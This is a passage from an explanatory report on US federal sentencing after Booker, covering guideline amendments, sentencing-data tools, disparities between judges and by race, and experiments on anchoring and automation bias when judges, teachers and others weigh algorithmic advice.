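The manual used to have a step between calculating the range and weighing the statutory factors, in which judges considered a "departure", a sentence outside the range on grounds listed in the manual. After *Booker*, judges could reach the same result with a variance, which relied on the statute and involved less procedure. In *Irizarry v. United States* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judge need not give the parties advance notice of a variance, although the rules required notice of some departures. By fiscal year 2024, according to the National Law Review, judges used variances in 32% of sentencings and departures in 4%.

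The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) deleted most of the departures in November 2025 but kept a few in another form, including reductions for defendants who help prosecutors convict someone else. It intended the change to be "outcome neutral", since judges may still use the facts that would have justified a departure to justify a variance.

The range has the same formal force as before, because judges could already vary on any of the deleted grounds. But the manual lost its advice about when its recommendation might not fit. A lawyer could once point to a ground that the Commission had approved, and a new judge could look through the list. The old provisions remain in an appendix, but judges no longer have to consider them.

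The Commission sent seven more amendments to Congress on 30 April 2026. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice* (2026) explains that amendments take effect on the chosen date, in this case 1 November, unless Congress acts to stop them. Resch (2026), in *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, describes one amendment as a major overhaul of the rules for defendants convicted on several counts. Another deletes 26 of the 298 adjustments for particular features of an offence, because no judge had applied them in five years. One of the deleted adjustments added two levels for brandishing a weapon while stealing cultural heritage objects.

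The amendment that affects the most cases is probably the one that adjusts money thresholds for inflation. Under the 2025 manual, the offence level for a robbery rose by one once the loss exceeded $20,000, and the new threshold is $25,000. If Marsh had taken $22,000, the change would have lowered his offence level from 25 to 24 and his range from 63–78 months to 57–71 months. Because judges must treat the current range as advice, they can also take next year's range into account. Law360's *Why Wait?* reports that some white-collar defence lawyers were successfully arguing for the lower sentences before the amendments took effect.

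Another amendment concerns the choice between prison and other punishments. The grid has four zones, from A, where probation is available, to D, where the guidelines recommend only imprisonment. Marsh is in Zone D. The Commission has now put the options for each zone beside the table, where judges will see them before they look up a number of months. It cited research that found demographic disparities in decisions about whether to imprison someone.

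The Supreme Court may also change how judges calculate the range. The manual contains official commentary as well as rules, and since *Stinson v. United States* (1993) judges have had to follow the commentary unless it conflicts with the law or plainly misreads the guideline. In Marsh's case, the commentary supplies both the definition of "brandished" and the instruction not to count the gun again when prosecutors bring the separate charge. Balls & Strikes' *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026) reports that the justices heard argument on 13 October 2026 about how far judges must defer to the commentary. The case involves Kendrick Beaird, a Dallas man whose earlier convictions barred him from having a gun. According to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*, the Court appeared sceptical of ending deference, and some justices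 worried that thousands of prisoners would ask for new sentences. Prisoners would have little reason to ask if the range did not affect their sentences.

### Is the sentencing database a second recommendation?

Federal judges can also look up the sentences other judges imposed. The Judiciary Sentencing Information platform (JSIN), which the Commission launched in 2021, is a public website that uses data from the last five years of federal sentences. For Marsh, the judge would select the robbery guideline and click on the box for level 24 and category II. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Judiciary Sentencing Information* page, the site then shows how sentences in that box compared with the guideline range, what share of defendants went to prison, and the average and median prison terms.

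These averages leave out defendants who earned a reduction by helping prosecutors. By default they also leave out anyone who got no prison time, and they count a life sentence as 470 months. If seven of ten defendants in a box got 60 months and three got probation, the default average is 60 months, but an optional filter that counts probation as zero lowers it to 42.

Soon after the launch, Yaeger (2021) objected in *Sentencing Commission Data Tool Is Deeply Flawed* that the averages omitted most of the lowest sentences while keeping all the highest. The Commission answers that the default figures suit a judge who has already decided on prison and wants to know how long. That is a fair point, but a judge who looks at the average first could easily take it for the typical outcome.

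The Commission says that the averages are not its recommendation and that judges should consult them only after calculating the range. The averages are not a recommendation as this report defines the term, because JSIN reports past sentences and does not propose one. But the statute directs judges to avoid unwarranted differences between similar defendants, so a judge who knows that such defendants received a median of, say, 50 months has a reason to impose a sentence close to that. In practice, this makes the median hard to distinguish from a recommendation. It is also more specific than the guideline range, which spans 14 months in Marsh's case.

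The two numbers are not independent either, because the judges whose sentences produced the median all started from the same range. A median inside the range therefore partly reflects the range's influence and should not count as separate confirmation. A median below the range is more informative, because it suggests that many judges considered the Commission's range and found it too high.

Researchers can test how much JSIN affects sentences. U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Studies Use of Online Tool in Presentence Reports* (2023) describes a two-year pilot by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, which began in March 2023. Probation officers in some districts put JSIN figures into their presentence reports, so researchers can compare those districts with districts whose reports do not include the figures. The comparison can measure only the effect of printing the figures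 in the report, because judges in every district can look them up.

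## What changed when the federal guidelines stopped binding judges

The *Booker* ruling of 12 January 2005 is a natural experiment in how judges sentence when the range no longer binds them. Only the range's formal force changed that day, while the grid, the judges and the waiting cases stayed the same. If judges had followed the range only because it was binding, many sentences should have moved out of it, whereas sentences should have changed little if judges would have chosen much the same ones anyway.

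Starr and Rehavi's *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* tracks sentences month by month, excluding immigration cases. When the guidelines became advisory, the share of sentences outside the guideline range jumped immediately from about 30% to about 40%, and it never returned to its earlier low. Nearly all of these sentences were below the range. About 60% of sentences still fell within it.

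The effect on time in prison was smaller still. Starr and Rehavi estimate that *Booker* itself added departures in about 8% of cases. The average departure was 29 months, so the ruling shortened the average sentence by about 2.3 months (0.08 × 29). Offence levels gradually rose over the following years and cancelled most of this reduction, since a rise of half a level adds about two months to the bottom of a typical range.

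### What else changed

*Booker* is flawed as an experiment because it changed the law for every serious federal offence on the same day, leaving no group of similar cases in which the guidelines still bound judges.

Other legal changes came shortly before and after *Booker*. In April 2003 Congress passed the PROTECT Act, which discouraged downward departures and told appeals courts to review some of them afresh instead of deferring to the trial judge. The period just before *Booker* was therefore unusually strict. In June 2004 the Supreme Court struck down a similar state system in *Blakely v. Washington*, and lawyers could see that the federal guidelines were at risk. In 2007 the Court's decisions in *Rita*, *Gall* and *Kimbrough* loosened the review of sentences on appeal. Meanwhile judges retired, prosecutors changed their policies and the mix of crimes shifted.

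To separate the effect of *Booker* from that of *Blakely*, Starr and Rehavi used only five of the regional circuits, where appeals courts had quickly ruled that *Blakely* did not affect the federal guidelines. Departures in those circuits did not change after *Blakely* but jumped after *Booker*, so the jump is hard to attribute to anything else. Changes that took years to appear are much harder to attribute to *Booker*.

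### Where sentences fall now

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* covers 66,036 cases from fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025.

| Sentence | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Within the range | 51.5% |
| Below the range, with the prosecution's backing | 25.2% |
| Below the range, without the prosecution's backing | 18.6% |
| Above the range | 4.8% |

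Variances made up 31.2% of all sentences, but that figure is a poor measure of judges' independence because it includes variances that prosecutors had proposed or agreed to and leaves out departures that judges made on their own. The 18.6% figure, which combines downward variances (17.2%) and departures (1.4%), better measures how often judges chose leniency without the prosecution's support. In about half of those downward variances, the defence had asked for a lower sentence and the prosecution had objected.

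The share of sentences within the guideline range fell from 51.4% in 2019 to 41.9% in 2022 and had recovered by 2025. The national rate depends heavily on immigration cases, so the recovery doesn't necessarily mean that judges are returning to the guidelines. In the 24,927 immigration cases in 2025, judges sentenced 69.8% of defendants within the range, compared with 40.3% of defendants in all other cases.

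Immigration cases have also become more common. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range for Immigration Offenders* counts 16,779 people sentenced under the immigration guidelines in 2022, or 26% of all cases. The Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range for Immigration Cases* counts 22,743 in 2025, or 34%. At the 2025 rates, this shift would add only two or three points to the national within-range share, which rose by almost ten. Other crimes do not seem to account for the rest. The Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range by Type of Crime* put the within-range share in 2022 at 37.5% for robbery, 40.7% for sexual abuse and 21.2% for tax crimes. Each had risen by only two to four points by 2025. If those crimes are typical, much of the national increase came from immigration sentences falling within the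 range more often, which is little evidence of how a judge would treat a bank robber like Marsh.

The non-immigration figure is also better for comparison with the years before *Booker*. Starr and Rehavi's numbers imply that about 70% of non-immigration sentences fell within the guideline range just before the ruling and about 60% just after it, compared with 40% in 2025. The comparison is rough because their figures come from five circuits and exclude identity theft. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics* also warns that changes in method in 2018 make some comparisons with earlier years unreliable. Still, a drop of 30 percentage points is too large for differences in definition alone to explain, and most of it came well after the initial decline.

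Differences between districts also need careful interpretation, because a low rate of sentences within the guideline range does not necessarily mean that judges are rejecting the guidelines. In 2025, judges in Northern California sentenced 11.8% of defendants within the range, while judges in Western Texas, which had more than 10,000 cases, did so for 76.4%. The rate in Southern California was 27.4%, largely because 48.1% of defendants got reductions under an early disposition programme, in which prosecutors offer shorter sentences for quick guilty pleas. Judges there used variances in only 10.3% of cases, about a third of the national rate.

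Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, adjusted for the recorded features of each case and defendant and still found large regional differences. Sentences in a district one standard deviation harsher than average were 7.8 months longer between 2000 and early 2003, and 11.3 months longer by 2008 and 2009. Differences between districts in how often judges sentenced below the guideline range did not grow much.

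### Differences between judges in the same courthouse

Comparing judges within the same courthouse avoids much of the problem of judges hearing different kinds of cases, because most federal courts assign cases more or less at random. Over enough cases, each judge should see similar defendants. If one judge's sentences are consistently longer, differences among defendants are unlikely to be the reason.

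Ryan Scott was the first to try this after *Booker*, using 2,262 cases from ten judges who sat in Boston throughout 2001–2008. Yang reports that Scott found the judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the gap between the lenient and harsh judges was more than two years. Some judges sentenced below the guideline range about as often as before, in roughly 16% of cases, while others increased their rate to as much as 53%.

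Ten judges are a small sample, and Yang found that differences between judges grew more in Boston than in the average courthouse. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the judge's identity explained 1.4% of the variation in sentence length before *Booker* and 8.0% after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, but the later result was not statistically significant.

Yang's own study was national. The Commission removes judges' names from its data, so Yang matched its records with two other databases, using details such as the month, offence and sentence length. Yang then tested whether each courthouse assigned cases at random by checking whether some judges saw defendants of a different age, sex, race, education or family size. Dropping the courthouses that failed left 270,334 cases.

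The table shows the size of one standard deviation from the courthouse average. A judge that far from the average is harsher (or, in the last column, more lenient) than about five in six colleagues.

| Period | Extra months, all prison sentences | Extra months, no mandatory minimum | Extra chance of a sentence below the range* |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 – April 2003 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 points |
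| PROTECT Act to *Booker* | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 points |
| *Booker* to *Gall* and *Kimbrough* | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 points |
| December 2007 – September 2009 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 points |

*Leaving out reductions for helping prosecutors.

The published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2014), covers almost 400,000 defendants and also reports that the differences between judges doubled. They did double if the comparison starts in 2000. But in the 2013 figures, about half of the increase in the first column came before *Booker*, when the guidelines were at their strictest. In cases without mandatory minimums, judges differed about as much in the last months of the binding system as they did in 2008 and 2009.

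The last column gives much stronger evidence that the ruling mattered. Differences between judges in how often they went below the range nearly doubled right after *Booker* and grew again after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*. It therefore seems safer to conclude that judges began to disagree more about whether to follow the range than to conclude that *Booker* alone doubled the differences in sentence length. Yang likewise attributes the growth to advisory guidelines combined with looser review on appeal.

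### Racial disparity and the prosecutors' response

In 2010 the Commission reported that the gap between black and white men's sentences in otherwise similar cases had grown from 5.5% before *Booker* to 23.3% after the 2007 rulings. A later update put the second figure at 19.5%. The Commission used these findings to argue for tighter limits on judges.

Starr and Rehavi object that the Commission counted cases as similar when they had the same guideline range. The range depends on decisions about charges, plea bargains and disputed facts, and racial disparity can enter through any of them.

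Suppose that a black man and a white man commit the same crime in 2004. They are charged differently, so the black man's guideline range starts at 70 months and the white man's at 60, and each gets the bottom of his range. The black man's sentence is ten months longer, but a study that adjusts for the range would find no gap. By 2009, the ranges for two such men start at 65 and 60 months, and the black man gets 68 months and the white man 60. The actual gap has fallen to eight months, but the gap after adjusting for the range has risen from zero to three.

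Starr and Rehavi linked records from four federal agencies, which let them compare men arrested for the same offence instead of men with the same guideline range. By that measure, the unexplained racial gap in sentence length went from 12.7 months in 2003 to 10.6 in 2009, a fall too small to be statistically significant. When they adjusted for the guideline range instead, the gap appeared to grow from 3.2 months to 6.5. They also looked for a sudden change in disparity when the guidelines became advisory, and found no increase and, if anything, a decrease.

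This is a convincing answer to the Commission's claim that disparity quadrupled, but it does not show that judges treat defendants equally. The arrest offence may already reflect biased policing, and the test for a sudden change cannot detect effects that build up slowly. Another study by Yang found larger racial disparities among judges appointed after *Booker*, an effect that would be easy to miss in the first few months.

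Prosecutors could still bind judges by bringing charges that carried mandatory minimum sentences. Starr and Rehavi found that, among people charged just after *Booker*, the gap between black and white defendants' rates of mandatory minimum convictions widened by six to eleven percentage points, mostly because the rate rose for black defendants. The change was concentrated in the first three months and then faded. They speculate that prosecutors were guarding against a wave of lenient sentences and relaxed when it did not come.

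Yang's evidence points to a more lasting response. Some judges saw mandatory minimums more often than others in the same courthouse, and these differences were larger after the 2007 rulings than in 2000–2003. If prosecutors had used mandatory minimums without regard to the judge, the rates should have been about equal. Prosecutors can add charges once they know who the judge is. In Marsh's case, a prosecutor who expected a generous variance could add the separate gun charge, with its 84-month minimum. In 2009 Patrick Fitzgerald, then the chief federal prosecutor in Chicago, told the Commission that prosecutors were far less willing to forgo a mandatory minimum when they expected a sentence well below the range.

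Neither study observed prosecutors' reasons directly, but the disparity involved is large. Starr and Rehavi's separate research on charging, covering 2007 to 2009, found a gap of about 10% between the sentences of black and white men with similar arrests and records, outside drug cases. Mandatory minimum charges accounted for at least half of that gap. Making the guidelines binding again would not remove this source of disparity, and it would give prosecutors' choice of charges more influence over the sentence.

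### Why many judges still follow the range

Judges may stay within the guideline range because the appeal rules make it the safer choice. Yang calculated that appeals courts reversed or sent back 36% of the sentencing cases before them in 2006 and 26% in 2008, after the Supreme Court had told them to defer more to sentencing judges. Judges also differed most in how often they went below the range after review had loosened. But Starr and Rehavi found no sudden drop in departures when the PROTECT Act tightened review, and the rise around *Gall* and *Kimbrough* began three months before the rulings. The rules also don't easily explain why judges stayed within the range in 75.0% of cases in Southern Georgia in 2025 but only 35.1% in Northern Georgia, since both districts answer to the same appeals court. Some of that gap may be due to differences in the types of cases they hear.

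Habit is a better-supported explanation. Judges appointed after *Booker* had never worked under binding guidelines. Yang found that, not counting reductions for cooperation, they were 4.6 percentage points more likely than longer-serving colleagues to sentence below the range. They were also 2.4 points more likely to sentence above it, so they seem less attached to the range, not simply more lenient. The difference did not depend on which president had appointed them. Habit would also fit the long decline outside immigration cases, because judges with lifetime appointments leave the bench slowly.

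This explanation has problems too. Yang had less than five years of sentences from the new judges, who may also have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Judges appointed before the guidelines existed, who had once sentenced without them, were less likely than others to go below the range, though Yang notes that Joshua Fischman and Max Schanzenbach had found these judges more likely to depart.

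The third explanation is anchoring, the influence of a number someone has already seen on their later judgement. Nancy Gertner, then a federal judge in Boston, predicted that anchoring would keep the guidelines powerful because appeals courts insisted that judges start with the range. Yang takes the newer judges' behaviour as a sign they are less anchored. That is possible, but they calculate the same range as other judges, so a difference based on experience looks more like habit.

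Judges may also stay within the range because they agree with it, or because the lawyers have already bargained over the facts to produce a range both sides can accept. Researchers cannot separate these possibilities from anchoring using court records, because every judge in the data had to calculate the range before choosing a sentence. They have to give judges the same case with different numbers to isolate the effect of the number.

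## Automation bias, anchoring and reasonable reliance

Psychologists have studied both anchoring and automation bias in controlled experiments. Automation bias means following automated advice, or failing to act because the system gave no warning, when other available evidence shows that the system is wrong.

The definition covers two errors. In *Automation*, a report for NASA on simulated flying, Skitka uses "commission error" to mean acting on wrong advice from an automated aid, and "omission error" to mean missing a problem that the aid did not flag.

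A judge could make either error in the case of Reed, the invented defendant charged with stealing a car. Suppose his file contains a letter confirming that he missed last year's hearing because he was in hospital. The letter changes neither his PSA scores nor the strict release terms that New Jersey's table recommends. A judge who has the letter but imposes those terms because the table recommends them makes a commission error. Suppose the file also contains a complaint that Reed has threatened a witness. None of the PSA's nine factors covers threats to witnesses, and a judge who overlooks the complaint because the assessment gave no warning makes an omission error.

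### Other reasons to follow or reject a tool

Several other habits can look like automation bias in a court's statistics, and each needs a different experiment to detect it.

| Pattern | What the judge does | What an experiment would vary |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Follows the tool against better evidence | Whether there is wrong advice or none |
| Anchoring | Moves towards a number already seen | The number, in the same case |
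| Distrust of algorithms | Discounts good advice because it comes from a machine | Whether the label says human or machine |
| Selective following | Follows the tool only when it suits an existing view | The advice, after recording the judge's view |
| Avoiding blame | Follows the tool because the decision is easier to defend | Whether others will see the advice |

Anchoring can happen even when the number is irrelevant, and the number can come from a person, such as a prosecutor who demands a ten-year sentence. Automation bias can happen without a number, such as when a tool recommends detaining someone.

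Distrust is common among judges. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 criminal judges and other officials in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing risk tool, which they called "useless" and "a waste of time". Lay people can have the opposite reaction. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported six experiments in which people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

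People can also trust a tool less than they should and still not check it enough. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants gave AI predictions too little weight overall but made less effort when the AI was confident. A judge who behaved this way would often reject good advice and still miss errors in the tool's confident predictions.

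*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) suggests that a lenient recommendation gives bail judges "reputational cover" if a released defendant commits a violent crime. A judge who follows a tool for this reason may know that it is wrong. Such incentives can matter more than a wish to be accurate. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi found that lay participants used machine advice more when paid to follow it, but not when paid for accurate bail predictions.

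### When deference is reasonable

Following a tool is often sensible. Suppose a tool correctly predicts in 70% of cases whether a defendant will come to court, and a judge does so in 65%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Multiplying the rates then gives the probability of each of the four possible outcomes.

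| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 45.5% | 19.5% |
| Judge wrong | 24.5% | 10.5% |

The judge and the tool disagree in 44% of cases (24.5 + 19.5). The question has only two answers, so one of them must be right each time. The tool is right in about 56% of these disagreements (24.5 / 44). A judge who knows these figures, and has no other reason to prefer either answer, should defer to the tool.

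But 56% is an average over all disagreements, and a little evidence about the particular case can reverse the odds. Suppose the judge has found a hospital letter like Reed's, and such letters turn up twice as often in disagreements where the judge is right as in those where the tool is right. The odds in the tool's favour then change from 24.5:19.5 to 24.5:39, which gives the tool a 39% chance of being right. Any evidence that favours the judge's answer by more than about 1.26:1 makes the judge more likely to be right than the tool.

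The assumption of independent errors is unrealistic because judges and tools use the same criminal records, and the same entries can mislead both. Suppose they are as accurate as before but disagree in only 20% of cases. In 12.5% of all cases the tool is then right and the judge wrong, and in 7.5% the reverse is true, so the tool is right in 62.5% of disagreements. When they agree, they are right only 72% of the time, compared with 81% when their errors were independent. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists treated AI predictions as independent of their own information when they were not, and also gave the predictions too little weight.

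The calculation also counts all mistakes equally. If a judge considers jailing someone unnecessarily twice as bad as releasing someone who then misses court, jail makes sense only when the chance that the person would miss court exceeds two-thirds. At 56%, the judge can accept that the tool is probably right and still reasonably release the defendant. (The arithmetic applies to predictions. At sentencing, nobody can check later whether 57 months was the correct answer.)

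Since deference can be reasonable, a judge who follows a tool into a mistake has not necessarily shown bias. Even an ideal judge who deferred in every disagreement would be wrong in 44% of them. Researchers can't detect bias from responses to correct advice either, because careful and careless judges will both follow it. To detect automation bias, a researcher has to give people wrong advice along with evidence that it is wrong, and compare them with people who see the same evidence without the advice. Occasionally, accidental errors supply the wrong advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl that used mistakes in sentencing guideline calculations to look for anchoring.

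### The founding laboratory studies

Research on automation bias began with aviation in the 1990s. In Skitka's experiment, 80 students monitored gauges and a map while steering a simulated aircraft through 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

In six events, the aid gave no prompt. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. In another six events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

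The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the others. The aid prevented more errors than it caused. A tool might do the same in court, so proof that it misleads judges in some cases would not settle whether a court should use it. Better average results also would not show that judges were checking its advice.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, attributed both errors to people using the aid as a shortcut instead of monitoring carefully. That seems plausible for students watching gauges that needed a response within ten seconds. A judge writing a sentencing decision has much more time, though a judge with a long list of bail hearings may not.

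### Judges and irrelevant numbers

Most psychological experiments on judges have tested anchoring, not automation bias. In the best-known experiment, conducted in Germany, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave about five months on average, compared with about eight for those who rolled a high number. *Confronting Cognitive “Anchoring Effect” and “Blind Spot” Biases In Federal Sentencing* (Bennett, 2014) highlights the German team's further finding that experienced judges were just as susceptible to anchors as novices but felt more certain of their decisions.

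Jeffrey Rachlinski, Andrew Wistrich and Chris Guthrie have run the largest series of experiments on American judges. An early study, which involved 167 federal magistrate judges according to Thomson Reuters, included a claim for a serious injury. Some judges first ruled on a frivolous motion arguing that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a case of that kind in federal court. *The Bizarre Effects of Anchoring*, the team's summary of its work on The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that those judges then awarded 29% less than judges who had not seen the motion.

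In a later experiment, the team asked 526 judges to set a fine for a noisy nightclub, supposedly named after its street address. Half the judges read that it was called "Roadhouse 58" and half that it was called "Roadhouse 11,866". The median fine was $1,000 for Roadhouse 58 and $1,683 for Roadhouse 11,866, and seven judges fined Roadhouse 11,866 exactly $11,866. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), so it is better evidence that an irrelevant number can affect judges than of how large the effect is.

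In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) tested more than 600 trial judges in the United States, Canada and the Netherlands with anchors that are harder to keep out of a courtroom. Judges imposed shorter sentences when they had to express them in months instead of years. They awarded more compensation after learning that the law capped it. Judges who had just sentenced a minor offender to several months gave a more serious offender far less time than judges who sentenced the more serious offender first.

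The experiments used short written cases with nobody's liberty at stake, and arguments from real lawyers might have prevented some of the effects. Still, the results suggest that judges have no settled scale for turning blame or suffering into a number.

Unlike a dice roll, the federal guideline range can teach a judge something relevant to the sentence. But if the judge in the invented bank robbery case plans to give Marsh 40 months, sees the range of 57–71 months and settles on 58, anchoring may also have contributed. The judge might have started from the range and adjusted too little, recalled mainly the facts that suited a sentence of that length, or come to see 40 months as small beside 57. Psychologists have proposed all three mechanisms for anchoring in general. We cannot tell from a single prison sentence how much of the 18-month increase came from learning and how much from anchoring.

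The research doesn't clearly count against guidelines. A judge without a guideline range would still see the prosecutor's demand, the statutory maximum and the previous defendant's sentence. Rachlinski and colleagues suggest that well-designed guidelines can limit the influence of irrelevant anchors, although they may introduce other problems.

### Judges and algorithmic advice

Few experiments have given algorithmic advice to real judges. In one, reported in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan asked 340 judges to sentence a man for a drug offence. The researchers described him as either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and gave some judges a risk assessment. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the probabilities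 of jail or prison.

| Defendant | Without risk assessment | With risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The same information made judges harsher towards the poor defendant and more lenient towards the affluent one. The two changes almost exactly cancel out, so a court that looked only at its overall incarceration rate would conclude that the tool had no effect. The researchers suggest that judges without the assessment treated poverty as a partial excuse, and that the assessment made them see it as a sign of future crime.

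The experiment shows that judges can interpret the same advice differently depending on whom it concerns. It cannot show automation bias, because the judges had no evidence that the assessment was wrong. The researchers chose a borderline case in which probation, jail and prison were all plausible, and they warn that the effect may be weaker in a real courtroom.

The closest thing to a test of automation bias among professionals is a study of teachers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list beside the work marked each of its five answers as right or wrong, so the correct grade was easy to calculate. The correct grade was 8 for some teachers, which made the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for the others, which made it too lenient. The researchers randomly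 attributed the suggested grade to a colleague or to an AI system, then asked the teachers for their own grades.

When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were an average of 1.38 points from the correct grade if they thought a colleague had suggested it, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had, a raw difference of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error under the human label. When the suggestion was too lenient, the average error was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant.

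Teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague only when the suggested grade was too harsh. Their answers to later questions suggest that those who thought the AI competent were more willing to let a low grade stand. But most of the remaining error had nothing to do with AI, since teachers were also well off the correct grade when they thought the suggestion came from a colleague. Every teacher saw a suggested grade, so the experiment cannot show how much of that error came from seeing a wrong one. Nobody has yet run the same test on judges, which would be worth doing because a harsh error in court can put somebody in jail.

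The other evidence comes mainly from lay people making predictions about defendants, and it suggests that algorithmic advice has a modest influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing machine advice. In another experiment, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, advice made lay predictions more accurate, but they were still considerably less accurate than the algorithm alone. *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* objects that studies like these often rely on people recruited online who read a few sentences about each case. A judge hears from lawyers, has decided hundreds of similar cases and may face criticism for the outcome.

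### What might help judges catch errors

The simplest countermeasure is a written warning, like the one Wisconsin requires when a sentencing judge receives a COMPAS score. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača 2021; summarised by Max Planck Law under the same title) tested Wisconsin's warnings on 878 Americans who had served on juries, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Putting the warnings in plainer language or adding that the machine's predictions were not very accurate made essentially no difference.

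Participants did follow the advice less when the researchers combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for accuracy, but they became less likely to follow it in the cases where it was closer to the truth. The calculation above shows why general suspicion does little good. If the judge who is right 65% of the time stops following a tool that is right 70% of the time, the judge avoids the tool's mistakes but makes slightly more of their own. A useful warning would have to help the judge recognise the cases in which the tool is likely to be wrong.

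Explaining an AI's reasoning can also make users less accurate when the AI is wrong. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave diagnostic cases to 257 medical students. Adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If the AI were right 70% of the time, explanations would raise overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, but the students would be worse at catching the AI's errors.

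In a study of two-person crews and people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense because people who have learned to doubt advice can check it, but when an aid fails to alert them, they have no advice to check. Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a clerk or a second judge would catch what the first one missed. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) found that targeted training made judges in Pakistan more likely to adopt an AI assistant, which is not the same as making them better at catching its mistakes.

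Another approach is to make judges record their own view before they see the tool's. Bennett, who had sentenced more than 4,000 people as a federal judge in Iowa, proposed this for the sentencing guidelines. The presentence report would begin with the defendant's history and the other statutory factors. The judge would write down a tentative range, then look at the guideline range and consider the reasons for any difference between the two. Any federal judge could adopt the procedure without a change in the law, because the judge would still calculate and consider the guideline range.

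Bennett argued that sentences had barely changed since *Booker* mainly because of anchoring, but there are other possible explanations. The proposal also can't hide the range completely, because a judge who has sentenced many armed bank robbers will know roughly what the grid recommends for Marsh before opening the report. The tentative range may also become an anchor itself.

Bennett also wanted to add other relevant figures later in the report to reduce the influence of the guideline range. Rachlinski and colleagues doubt that adding numbers works, because people tend to focus on one of the available anchors. The earlier part of Bennett's proposal seems more valuable, partly because a record of the judge's first view would let researchers measure how much the range changed the sentence.

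Courts can also require judges to give reasons. They usually demand fuller reasons for overriding a recommendation than for following it, as the federal rules do for sentences outside the guideline range. This gives a busy judge a reason to follow the tool even when it is wrong. A rule requiring judges to name the most important fact the tool did not consider would apply equally whether they followed the recommendation or overrode it, and might catch some omission errors.

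The evidence that giving reasons helps is indirect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots in a simulator that they would be accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. A duty to give reasons could fail in the same way if judges met it with standard paragraphs.

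Finally, courts could plant errors in judges' training by mixing in files with deliberately wrong recommendations, without saying which ones they were, and then count how many the judges caught. Using live cases would be hard to justify, since a missed error could send a real person to jail. Some judges would need to see the same files without recommendations, because judges also overlook things when no tool is involved. A court would also need a fair number of files, because a judge who caught 12 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Planted errors mainly measure automation bias, and whether they also reduce it would depend on what judges did with the results.

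### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policies on how people should supervise government algorithms, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Many allow a government to use an algorithm for serious decisions as long as a person has the final say. Green argues that these policies depend on an ability people lack, since most research suggests that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors or judge when to override it.

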